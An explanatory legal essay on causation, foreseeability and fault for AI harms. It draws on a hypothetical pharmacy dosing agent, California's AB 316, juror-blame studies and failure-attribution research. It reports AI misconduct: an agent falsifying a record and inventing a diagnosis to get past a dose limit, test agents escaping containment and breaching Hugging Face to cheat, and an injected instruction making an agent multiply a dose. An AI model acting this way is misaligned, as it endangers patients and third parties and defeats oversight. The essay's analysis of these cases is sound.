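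The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how English law applies to new technology, reached a similar position in its July 2026 legal statement on AI harms. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce saw autonomous acts by AI as closer in substance to human decisions, but worried that there might then be nobody to hold responsible. The taskforce concluded that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for such acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The statement doesn't bind any court, as Pinsent Masons points out, though judges have few English cases on AI harm to follow instead.

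Kowert also expects the all-or-nothing defence to fail. A developer that would once have escaped liability completely will more often pay a percentage of the damages, and whoever else was careless (the pharmacy, in variant 5) will pay the rest.

### How generally to describe the harm

The taskforce's conclusion depends mostly on the words "of the kind in question", because any event looks foreseeable if described vaguely enough and unforeseeable if described in enough detail. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants against AI developers to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the particular chain of events. Variant 5 allows at least four accurate descriptions.

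| What happened | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| A patient received the wrong dose | Yes, if it knew that pharmacies used the model |
| An agent got past a safety check | Yes, because its own tests had shown this |
| An agent altered a medical record to get past a safety check | Probably, although its tests may have involved other kinds of data |
| An agent invented a cancer diagnosis so that a dose limit would no longer apply | Probably not |

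Whether a company was careless can depend on how broadly the danger is described. Kowert explains that courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that removing the agent's permission to edit records would cost the pharmacy $500 a year, and that each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that some harmful edit by the agent will cause a $1,000,000 injury. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so the pharmacy is careless if it leaves the permission in place. But if only an invented cancer diagnosis counts, and its chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10, which would not justify spending $500.

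Some courts require the harm that occurred to be serious and likely enough to justify the precaution by itself. Under that approach the pharmacy wins, since $10 is less than $500. Kowert finds that the modern trend is to ask only whether the harm was among the dangers that together made the conduct careless, in which case the pharmacy loses. The modern rule seems better, because otherwise a company could divide any large risk into enough small ones to make every precaution look unnecessary.

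Section 29 also helps to choose between the rows of the table. Letting the agent edit records was careless because a false record can lead to the wrong treatment, which is what happened. The particular diagnosis doesn't matter, since it could as easily have been epilepsy. Likewise, the developer was at fault for selling a model that sometimes changed data to get past a refusal, so the third row is about right for both companies.

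This does not settle every case. The pharmacy might catch the overdose in time, but the patient might read the false diagnosis on her phone, believe she has cancer and crash her car in distress. The crash falls outside the danger if we describe it as "wrong treatment because of a false record", but inside if we describe it as "injury because of a false record". Both descriptions are reasonable, and the Restatement has no formula for choosing between them.

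Abungu is more concerned about judges who end a case before a jury hears it. American judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care, and many consider foreseeability at that stage. In Abungu's example, an AI agent that schedules surgery wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data in a way nobody could have predicted. In a state such as New York, where courts look closely at the facts before recognising a duty, the judge might accept this and dismiss the claim. In Oregon, courts more or less presume foreseeability at the duty stage, so the claim would go ahead.

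Abungu proposes that judges in states like New York should treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) The heart patient's family could then get their case to a jury without showing that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful, or that the harm was not a foreseeable result of what it did.

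The proposal would help patients reach a jury, but the jury in variant 5 would still have to choose a row of the table. Abungu is content with that and thinks juries already treat both sides fairly at this stage. But existing case law gives juries mixed guidance. Abungu's survey lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons a claim can fail, while *Derdiarian* suggests that the precise chain matters little.

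Abungu defends the proposal by arguing that developers choose unpredictability when they use large neural networks for better performance instead of simple decision trees or rule-based systems that anyone can inspect. This is a fair point, but it doesn't fully support the proposal. A decision tree can't read a clinician's message written in ordinary English, so choosing a language model for that job isn't careless in itself. The pharmacy's decision to let the model edit medical records without asking anyone is much easier to criticise.

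### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, restricts this defence. Under the new *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

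An earlier version of the bill had no such exceptions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records an objection from two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. In variant 5, the statute seems to sort the likely arguments as follows.

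| Argument | Who would make it | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent altered the record by itself, so we did not cause the overdose | Either company | No |
| Fixing the fault we found in testing would not have prevented this alteration | Developer | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected an agent to invent a diagnosis | Either company | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
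| The pharmacy should never have let the agent edit records | Developer | Yes, as evidence about comparative fault |
| The jury should assign 40 per cent of the fault to the agent | Either company | Probably not, since software is neither a person nor, on a natural reading, an entity |

Courts will have to separate the arguments in the first and third rows, which rely on almost the same evidence. A developer can no longer argue that it isn't liable because the agent acted independently, but it can argue that no one could have foreseen the agent's independent action. The sensible reading is that autonomy alone is never an excuse, which leaves California close to the UK taskforce's position.

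The statute therefore has a modest effect. It removes the defence that *Legal Causation and AI* warned about, and it probably stops defendants from directing part of the damages to a party that can't pay. But the committee found no case in which that defence succeeded. The closest was Air Canada's failed attempt to deny responsibility for its chatbot. The patient must still prove every element of her claim, and the statute doesn't settle how generally a court should describe the harm.

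### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest dispute so far over whether an agent's conduct was foreseeable concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's statements, which City & State Pennsylvania (2026) quotes, the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would improve their results, and found ways to reach secret information there to cheat. KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

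Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation soon afterwards.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during such experiments, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that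 agents had escaped.

The state has described the harm in general terms, as Abungu would predict. OpenAI could answer that nobody expected its agents to look for test answers on one particular company's servers, but that seems a weak answer if the allegations are true. The reason to isolate and watch a model while it practises hacking is that it might get out and hack someone, and that danger depends little on who the victim is. *Dorset Yacht* is a close parallel, since the supervisors were on duty to stop the young offenders from leaving, and it hardly mattered whose yacht the offenders damaged. Even Lord Reid's stricter test might be satisfied if agents had already escaped in the weeks before.

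The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But only the incidents before the attack can show that OpenAI should have expected it, because courts judge foreseeability by what a defendant knew or should have known when it acted.

The suit was a few weeks old in early December 2026, and these are still allegations. A judgment might also be less useful as a guide to negligence law than its subject suggests, because California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A judge could order OpenAI to change its testing without deciding whether the agents' conduct would break the causal chain in an ordinary claim for damages.

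### When a person acts after the developer

Hart and Honoré's rule applies more strongly when the intervening actor is human. In AI pipelines, this person is often a stranger who attacks the agent, a user who misuses it, or a professional who approves its work.

Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a letter telling any AI that reads it to multiply the dose by ten, and the pharmacy's agent follows it. Under the traditional rule, the stranger's act breaks the causal chain because it was free, deliberate and fully informed. The UK taskforce's analogy supports the same conclusion. A knife manufacturer presumably knows that some buyers will stab people, but the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain.

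Two taxi cases show how American courts approach deliberate wrongdoing. In the case before the Connecticut Supreme Court (2019), a driver left a taxi unattended with the keys inside, and teenagers stole it and crashed into a pedestrian. Connecticut no longer treats a careless later act as a superseding cause, but an unforeseeable crime or intentional wrong can still be one. In the other case, a man was hurt while trying to rescue a taxi driver from an attack. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts a lower court's view that even an intentional crime does not break the causal chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the risks of the defendant's conduct.

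An agent that follows instructions from any document it reads resembles a taxi left with the keys in it. The main reason to stop an agent from obeying strangers' text is that the text might be harmful. Posner's rule therefore applies, and a defendant with a duty to guard against a certain kind of act can't use that act as an excuse. The taskforce accepts a similar exception where a company should have prevented the misuse but didn't. The pharmacy is easier to hold liable than the developer because it already owes its patient a duty of care, whereas the developer may have no relationship with her. Goldberg and Zipursky would want more than foreseeability before holding the developer liable.

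Victims face a different difficulty when a user misuses the model. An essay in Noema gives the hypothetical example of someone who gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to run a large internet scam. If the developer had done all the standard testing and training, the victims would probably lose because they couldn't show carelessness, even if the developer's engineers doubted that the safeguards would hold. The court would therefore never reach the question of intervening acts. If the developer was careless, under the taskforce's approach, the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances must be before its supplier is liable for misuse.

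A clinician who approves an order without reading it is less likely to break the causal chain, because her act is neither deliberate nor informed. Her approval is meant to catch errors, but people who check long runs of mostly correct orders predictably stop looking closely. Her carelessness is therefore one of the dangers of supplying a model that makes errors. She may well be liable too. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that professionals could be negligent if they fail to validate an AI's output. In Connecticut and states with similar rules, a jury would then divide the fault between her and the suppliers.

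A human who takes over a problem and handles it carelessly can still relieve the earlier party of responsibility. In *Braun v. New Hope Township*, which Kowert also describes, a farmer's tractor broke a "road closed" sign in the middle of a road. The township learned of this and put the sign back up, but lower and at the side of the road. A month later there was an accident. The court held that the township's poor repair relieved the farmer of liability. A clinician who notices the tenfold dose, cancels the order and then types another wrong dose is in the township's position. If she notices the dose and approves it anyway, the suppliers also have a strong argument that her informed decision broke the chain, as it might in a criminal case.

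### Suicide after conversations with a chatbot

Suicide is the hardest of these acts for the law to classify. American courts traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain. They made exceptions when the defendant's wrong had so disturbed the person's mind that the act was not really free, and when the defendant had a duty to protect the person from self-harm. Posner's example of the second exception is a hospital that fails to watch a patient it knows is suicidal. In England, the House of Lords held in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008) that an employer was liable for the suicide of a worker who had become severely depressed after an accident caused by the employer's fault.

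Two American lawsuits raise this question about chatbots. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Google faced a claim as a component supplier. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether a 14-year-old's suicide broke the causal chain.

The family of Adam Raine, a California high school student who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family alleged that ChatGPT systematically isolated Raine from them and helped him plan his death (Insurance Journal, 2025). In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed, among other things, Raine's own misuse of the product. AB 316 would not exclude the misuse argument, because that argument concerns what a person did, not the AI's autonomy.

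Hart and Honoré's rule helps the companies less than it seems to, because a teenager in a mental health crisis, whose judgement the chatbot has allegedly distorted, is hardly making a free and informed choice. The risk standard looks even worse for them, because if it was careless to supply a chatbot that would encourage self-harm in a vulnerable user, suicide was the danger that made it careless.

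The companies have a better argument about duty. A hospital takes charge of a patient it knows to be suicidal, while a chatbot company has millions of users and may know nothing about any one of them. That difference matters less when the user has repeatedly told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because the company's system has then received the warning. The company can reply that no employee read the conversation, but a company that relies on software for conversations no human reads has the same reason as the pharmacy to expect that courts will not let it deny responsibility for what the software received and how it responded.

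## How people assign cause and blame among AI, user and developer

American juries often decide whether a later act broke the causal chain, and they also divide the fault among the parties. The judge gives them a legal test, but a word like "foreseeable" leaves a lot to common sense. Experiments on how ordinary people judge harm involving AI may therefore help predict verdicts. They matter less in other systems. English judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury, and German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

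### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party caused the loss, from 0 to 100. They also rated blame and foreseeability, and estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

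The table shows the average ratings for cause. Between 50 and 56 people read each of the first four stories, and about 80 read each of the others.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| Same, but the user wants to fund a political campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| User orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
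| AI asks the user for money, user chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| AI orders the user to hack | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| User asks for money, developer skipped safety tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| User asks for money, AI has two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (agentic tool) | |
| User orders the hacking, AI has two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (agentic tool) | |

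In the first story, the AI and Brown are both but-for causes, since the AI would not have robbed the bank without his request. But participants rated the AI almost twice as high as Brown. Their ratings seem closer to a judgement of legal cause, in which a court has to choose among factual causes.

The order reversed when Brown told the AI to hack the bank, even though the AI still carried out the theft. This fits Hart and Honoré's emphasis on deliberate human choices. But people's ratings did not follow control very closely. When the AI chose its own goal, Brown had only mentioned his political plans, yet he still scored 48 for cause and 49 for blame, about the same as when he had asked for the money.

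Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. A human who chose to hack after a vague request scored 92.7, while an AI that did the same scored 79.5. A human who ordered the hacking scored 82, while an AI that gave the same order scored 56.3. They suggest that people see AI as less autonomous, because a human can refuse an instruction more easily than a tool can. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had.

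Variant 5 is the dosing variant closest to these stories, because the agent chose to falsify a patient's record. Jurors might well see the agent as the main cause, even in California, where AB 316 stops a company from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The experiments are a poorer guide to variants 1 to 4, which involve only mistakes.

### Adding the developer

In the fourth experiment, participants also read about the company that made the AI. In one story, the company's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped tests that might have revealed the problem.

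Participants rated the developer about 80 for cause in both stories, although it was further from the theft than the AI. They thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm when it ignored its test results (80.8) than when it skipped tests (61.7), but their ratings of cause and blame did not differ significantly between the two stories. A criminal court, by contrast, would care a great deal about whether the company knew of the danger.

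When Brown had only asked for money, adding the developer lowered his causal rating from 50.9 to 38.1. The AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 73.3, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human party changes how people judge the other humans but has little effect on how they judge the AI.

The evidence for this is weak. Carro and Lagnado compare the developer story with the second experiment, in which participants read about Brown's political campaign. The developer story leaves the campaign out, so the first experiment is arguably a better baseline. Compared with the first experiment, Brown's rating fell by 4 points and the AI's by 7. Even compared with the second, Brown's rating for cause did not fall significantly more than the AI's.

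There is better support for the finding that participants rated the theft as more likely to have happened without Brown when they knew about the careless developer (57 out of 100) than when they didn't (41). Perhaps they thought that an untested AI would sooner or later have robbed a bank for somebody else. The but-for test concerns this particular theft, so a judge might need to tell jurors to ignore what other users would have done.

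If adding a developer does help the user, a clinician sued alongside a model developer has good reason to emphasize the tests the developer didn't run. But the AI would still have a high rating, and a verdict can't hold an AI liable. If jurors treat the AI's conduct as the developer's, the developer will pay nearly all the damages, but if they divide the AI's share among everyone in the case, the clinician will pay for some of it too. Carro and Lagnado's ratings can't show which would happen, because participants rated each party separately and the numbers didn't have to add up to 100.

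### Splitting the AI into parts

In the last experiment, a language model planned the theft and an "agentic tool" carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, participants rated him 25 for cause, about half his rating when the scenario involved a single AI. The drop is still 17 points if the first experiment is the baseline, so this finding looks more reliable than the one about the developer.

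Splitting the model's error in two also reduced the clinician's share under the formulas for causal shares. People apparently do something similar without a formula. A user's lawyer would therefore want to describe the AI as many parts, while the supplier's lawyer would prefer to call it one system.

Participants also rated the tool about 10 points higher than the language model in this story. That might help a model developer at the expense of a pharmacy whose agent software places the orders. But the story didn't name the company that supplied either part, and people may answer differently when they know.

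### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the AI's share of fault when jurors learn that it can't bear any. They taught 199 Americans a simple version of negligence law and gave each of them two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website. The agent deletes old files from a server he shares with a neighbour, who loses $100,000.

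Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then divided it again among only the first three. In the first round, 36 per cent of those in the analysis gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

Three participants began with identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript but revised them differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
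|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| The remaining participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The participant who assigned the deployer 55 per cent transferred all of the AI's fault to it. The one who chose 47 per cent kept the other parties in roughly their original proportions. The one who chose 30 per cent moved fault onto the victim and the user, and reduced the deployer's share. If the loss were $1,000,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of fault, this third participant's change would cost the victim $150,000.

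Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage". Some of the AI's fault went to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. But counting all of these answers as leakage assumes that all of the AI's fault belongs to the deployer. If we count only answers that gave the victim or the user more than proportional rescaling would, the figure drops to 27 per cent. The lower figure seems fairer, because American courts often rescale shares of fault in proportion when one party can't pay.

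Some of the change may also have come from jurors simply reconsidering their answers, since no comparison group repeated the exercise with the AI still on the list. The deployer had also developed the AI in these cases, so we can't infer from the results how jurors would divide fault between a pharmacy and a separate model developer.

Nguyen and colleagues then explained how the percentages would determine payments, and a calculator showed the amounts as participants typed. Some participants learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned rules without one. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10 per cent to exactly 51, the point at which it might have to pay the user's share as well, and justified the change with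 a promise about data safety that was not in the case. But most participants didn't seem to distort the facts to help the victim.

### Why the experiments disagree

Other researchers have found that people blame the human more than the AI. The results conflict in large part because the experiments made different comparisons.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. But when a human and a machine share the driving, people usually blame the human more. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even when they accepted that a wandering mind had made it harder to step in. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed two British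 samples of 321 and 1,042 people about driving and air traffic control. Participants generally blamed the AI more than the human, except when the AI worked as a "trainee", a middle level of automation.

A clinician who approves an agent's orders is in a shared arrangement of this kind, so jurors may judge her more harshly than they would judge Brown. The experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues suggests a partial defence. They asked 1,202 American adults about a cancer patient who was harmed by a chemotherapy dose after her doctor had consulted an AI. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants considered a doctor who accepted it more reasonable than one who rejected it (5.45 against 4.74 out of 7). When it recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted it made little difference to their ratings. This defence may not extend to a tenfold overdose, which is a mistake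 rather than an unusual treatment. Participants also judged only whether the doctor had acted reasonably, with causation taken as given.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Carro and Lagnado directly. In one of its studies, 302 people imagined that they and a teammate had processed bank loans and that the team had discriminated against applicants. They assigned themselves more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was human (47.8 against 40.8 out of 100). The gap was larger in a later study, where participants judged someone else's team.

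However, this experiment compares humans with different teammates, while Carro and Lagnado compare a human with an AI. Participants also didn't know which teammate had made the mistake, whereas Brown's story makes clear that the AI chose the crime. Both results could be right if people blame the AI when they know it chose the harm, and blame the human when they can't tell who did. In that case, poor records would tend to shift blame onto the clinician.

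When people assign blame, whether a party is human may matter less than whether it broke a rule. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in three studies with 628 people that participants blamed rule-breakers more, whether human or machine, and that blaming one party reduced blame for the other. The developer behaved badly in both of Carro and Lagnado's stories, which may also explain its high ratings. Their results therefore don't show how jurors would react to a developer that was liable without fault.

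Wording can also change the answers. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) found that people assign responsibility differently when a sentence presents the AI as acting. In Brown's story, the AI takes "the initiative" and decides "autonomously". A defence lawyer might describe the events that way, while a claimant's lawyer could say that the company's software transferred the money.

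### What a mock jury would need to test

In most of these experiments, people online read a short invented story and answered alone, with no legal instructions and nothing at stake. Jurors hear days of disputed evidence and then have to persuade one another. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a trial by teaching participants legal tests and showing them the effect on damages, but the participants didn't deliberate and all had at least a bachelor's degree. The study's definition of fault also included the but-for test, so a juror who applied it strictly to variant 2 would have found nobody at fault.

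A better study would use the dosing case, with the developer, the pharmacy, the database company and the clinician as separate parties. Groups of six would hear short arguments from each side, receive a real jury instruction and agree on a percentage for each party. Researchers would record each person's answer before and after the discussion to see whether talking reduces or spreads leakage.

They could then vary one thing at a time between groups, such as whether the developer was careful or careless, or whether the AI is described as one system or as a model, agent software and a database. A comparison group would keep the AI on the verdict form, which would distinguish leakage from jurors changing their minds. Giving some groups variant 2 and others variant 3 would show whether jurors notice that a rejected order never reached the patient.

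This would take many more people, because members of a group influence each other, so each group counts as roughly one observation. Fifty groups of six for each of four versions would need 1,200 participants. Nguyen and colleagues spent about $3,000 on 199 people, so at the same rate this study would cost about $18,000, plus pay for the extra hours of argument and deliberation.

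## Whether the component that failed can be identified

In most of those experiments, the researchers told participants what each party had done. A real patient may know only that she received ten times the right dose. Before a court can apply any test of causation, someone has to work out from the records whether the model misread a unit, the database held a wrong entry or the clinician muted a warning.

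### What the records contain and who holds them

An agent produces a long text record as it works, but several companies hold parts of it. The table lists what the patient's lawyer would want in the dosing case.

| Record | Usual holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's request and the agent's standing instructions | Pharmacy | Whether the unit was ambiguous from the start |
| Exact model version, sampling settings and the number that started the random draws | Model developer (the pharmacy may know only the version's name) | Whether an expert can rerun the same model |
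| The model's replies and its tool calls | Pharmacy | Which dose the model calculated, and which values the agent used |
| Database entries and outgoing warnings, with their history | Tool provider | Whether the entry was corrupt that day, and whether a warning went out |
| Messages between sub-agents | Each sub-agent's supplier, and the pharmacy if it logs them | Which sub-agent introduced the wrong figure |
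| Approvals and alert settings, with dates | Pharmacy, or the clinician's employer | Who approved the order, and when the clinician muted warnings |

The pharmacy is the best place to start, because its agent software carries the messages between the model and the tools. But the software has to save both what each component received and what it produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected complete records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. In 66 per cent of cases, a language model that searched these records named the same component that experts had blamed, and in 30 per cent it named the exact step. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent.

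A pharmacy that saves only its agent's answers could lose evidence in the same way. In variant 2, where the misreading and a corrupted database entry were each enough to cause the overdose, the pharmacy's log would contain the tenfold dose but not the corrupted number from the database.

### Finding the error by reading the log

Computer scientists use the term failure attribution for identifying, from records, which component made an AI system's task go wrong and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the problem for systems of several agents and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours deciding which agent and step to blame for each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own answers.

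Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job. The models scored best at finding the agent (53.5 per cent) when they read the whole log at once, and best at finding the step (14.2 per cent) when they read the log one step at a time.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, got much better results on the same failures. Their method works backwards from the wrong answer, traces how an error spread from one step to the next, and looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves. It then shortlists up to four steps and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. Of the eleven methods they compare, it has the best scores for identifying the step responsible.

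| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Who&When, average | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | Who&When, average | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | Who&When, average | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
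| Chen and colleagues, full records and reruns | Their own 220 failures | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The 2025 step score was barely better than guessing. The 50 per cent that Liao and colleagues reached is a real improvement, although the runs in that group have at most ten steps to choose from. Both teams' main results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the best current models might do better. (Liao and colleagues also tried three newer open-weight models, which did worse.)

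A court mostly needs to know which company was responsible, so the agent scores matter more than the step scores. The accuracy of 67 to 74 per cent is an average over web searches and similar tasks, and nobody knows how accurate the method would be on overdoses. It may therefore not be enough for a civil claim, even though causation there only has to be more likely than not.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise the more basic objection that someone reading a finished log can see that an odd step came before the failure, but can't tell whether that step caused it.

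### The benchmark's definition is a but-for test

Zhang and colleagues define the "decisive error" as the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among several mistakes that pass it, so it has the same problems as the but-for test.

In **variant 1**, the model's misreading and the database's failure to block the order both qualify, and the tie-break selects the misreading because it came first, which leaves out the database company. Chen and colleagues use a different rule, under which an early mistake isn't decisive if a later component was supposed to catch it. Their rule selects the database's failure and so leaves out the developer. A court would find that both companies were factual causes.

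In variant 2, neither the misreading nor the corrupted entry is decisive, but the benchmark requires an answer. The only step whose correction would have saved the patient is the last one, when the agent placed the order. An expert might well choose that step and so blame the pharmacy, even though it took reasonable care.

Zhang and colleagues' wording allows yet another answer. They write that after the correction, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting the first error also corrects the second, so the company that made the first error takes all the blame.

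In variant 4, where the database sent no warning and the clinician had muted warnings anyway, only the model's error is decisive. The muting might not appear in the log of the run, since the clinician could have changed that setting days earlier. A patient who relied on this definition would sue the model's developer and overlook the database and the clinician.

Newer benchmarks only partly address this. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to be at fault in the same failure, which at least makes the right answer to variant 2 possible. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. Building failures this way removes the experts' guesswork, but it also guarantees that every labelled error is a but-for cause. A case like variant 2 therefore can't occur in the data, and a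 high score would be no evidence that a method can handle one.

### Rerunning the pipeline

An expert can also test an explanation with an experiment that engineers call replay. They restore the pipeline to its state just before the suspect step, change one thing, and let the agent continue to see whether the harm still occurs.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used replay to test 13 recent models as investigators. They collected 62 failures by small AI agents in a simulated back office for an online shop, where the tasks included paying compensation for late deliveries. Each investigator read the record of a failure and proposed a replacement for the action at one step. Canale and Soulis five times made the replacement and let the original agent continue. They then did the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

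The best investigator, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo and the weakest raised it by 32, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. These results are encouraging, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can work without being made at the original cause. When they gave one model the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 per cent of them, and a lawyer would raise this inconsistency when cross-examining an expert who had relied on the model.

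The placebo matters because agents don't behave the same way on every run. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. If the developer's expert replaces the database, reruns the order once and gets the right dose, that rerun might have produced the right dose even with the original database.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) recommends rerunning each version of the pipeline many times and comparing how often the harm occurs. Repeated runs are necessary even with deliberate randomness switched off, because shared servers also make outputs vary.

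Estimating a probability to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 reruns, to within 5 points about 400, and to within 1 point about 9,600. These figures assume a 95 per cent confidence level and a true probability near a half, which requires the most reruns.

The expert also has to choose where to restart. If a model misreads a unit 3 times in 10,000, all of 100 reruns started before the misreading will probably be safe, but most of those started just after it may end in an overdose. Restarting earlier also gives every later step another chance to go differently, so an irrelevant early step can look important. Shah addresses this by selecting the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference. Zhang and colleagues select the earliest decisive mistake, so an expert could identify different companies from the same evidence depending on which rule they used.

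### What the rerun figures prove

Suppose an expert restarts the dosing pipeline from just after the model's reply, 100 times with the misreading and 100 times with the correct reading (the figures are invented). With the misreading, 80 runs end in an overdose rather than all 100, because the database catches some of the orders. With the correct reading, 30 runs still end in an overdose, because another agent sometimes treats a ten-day total as a daily dose.

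The misreading clearly makes an overdose more likely, by an estimated 50 percentage points. Because the reruns vary by chance, the true increase could be anywhere from about 38 to 62 points. But the patient has to show that the misreading caused the overdose in her case.

If the same 100 situations occurred with and without the misreading, there would be 80 overdoses with it and 30 without it. At most 30 of the 80 would have happened anyway, so the misreading made the difference in at least 50 of them, or 62.5 per cent. It made the difference in at most 70, or 87.5 per cent, because only 70 situations are safe without it. If nothing distinguishes the patient's case from the other overdoses, the chance that the misreading was a but-for cause lies between those two percentages. That is enough for a civil claim but well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

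Even the civil result is slightly uncertain. With 100 runs of each version, chance variation could put the lower figure between about 49 and 73 per cent. With 1,000 runs of each and the same proportions, the range would be about 59 to 66 per cent.

The log may be more informative than the statistics. If it shows that the other agent handled the daily dose correctly that day, that rules out the main alternative explanation, and the accident would almost certainly not have happened without the misreading. If it shows that the agent confused the two figures, the accident looks like variant 2.

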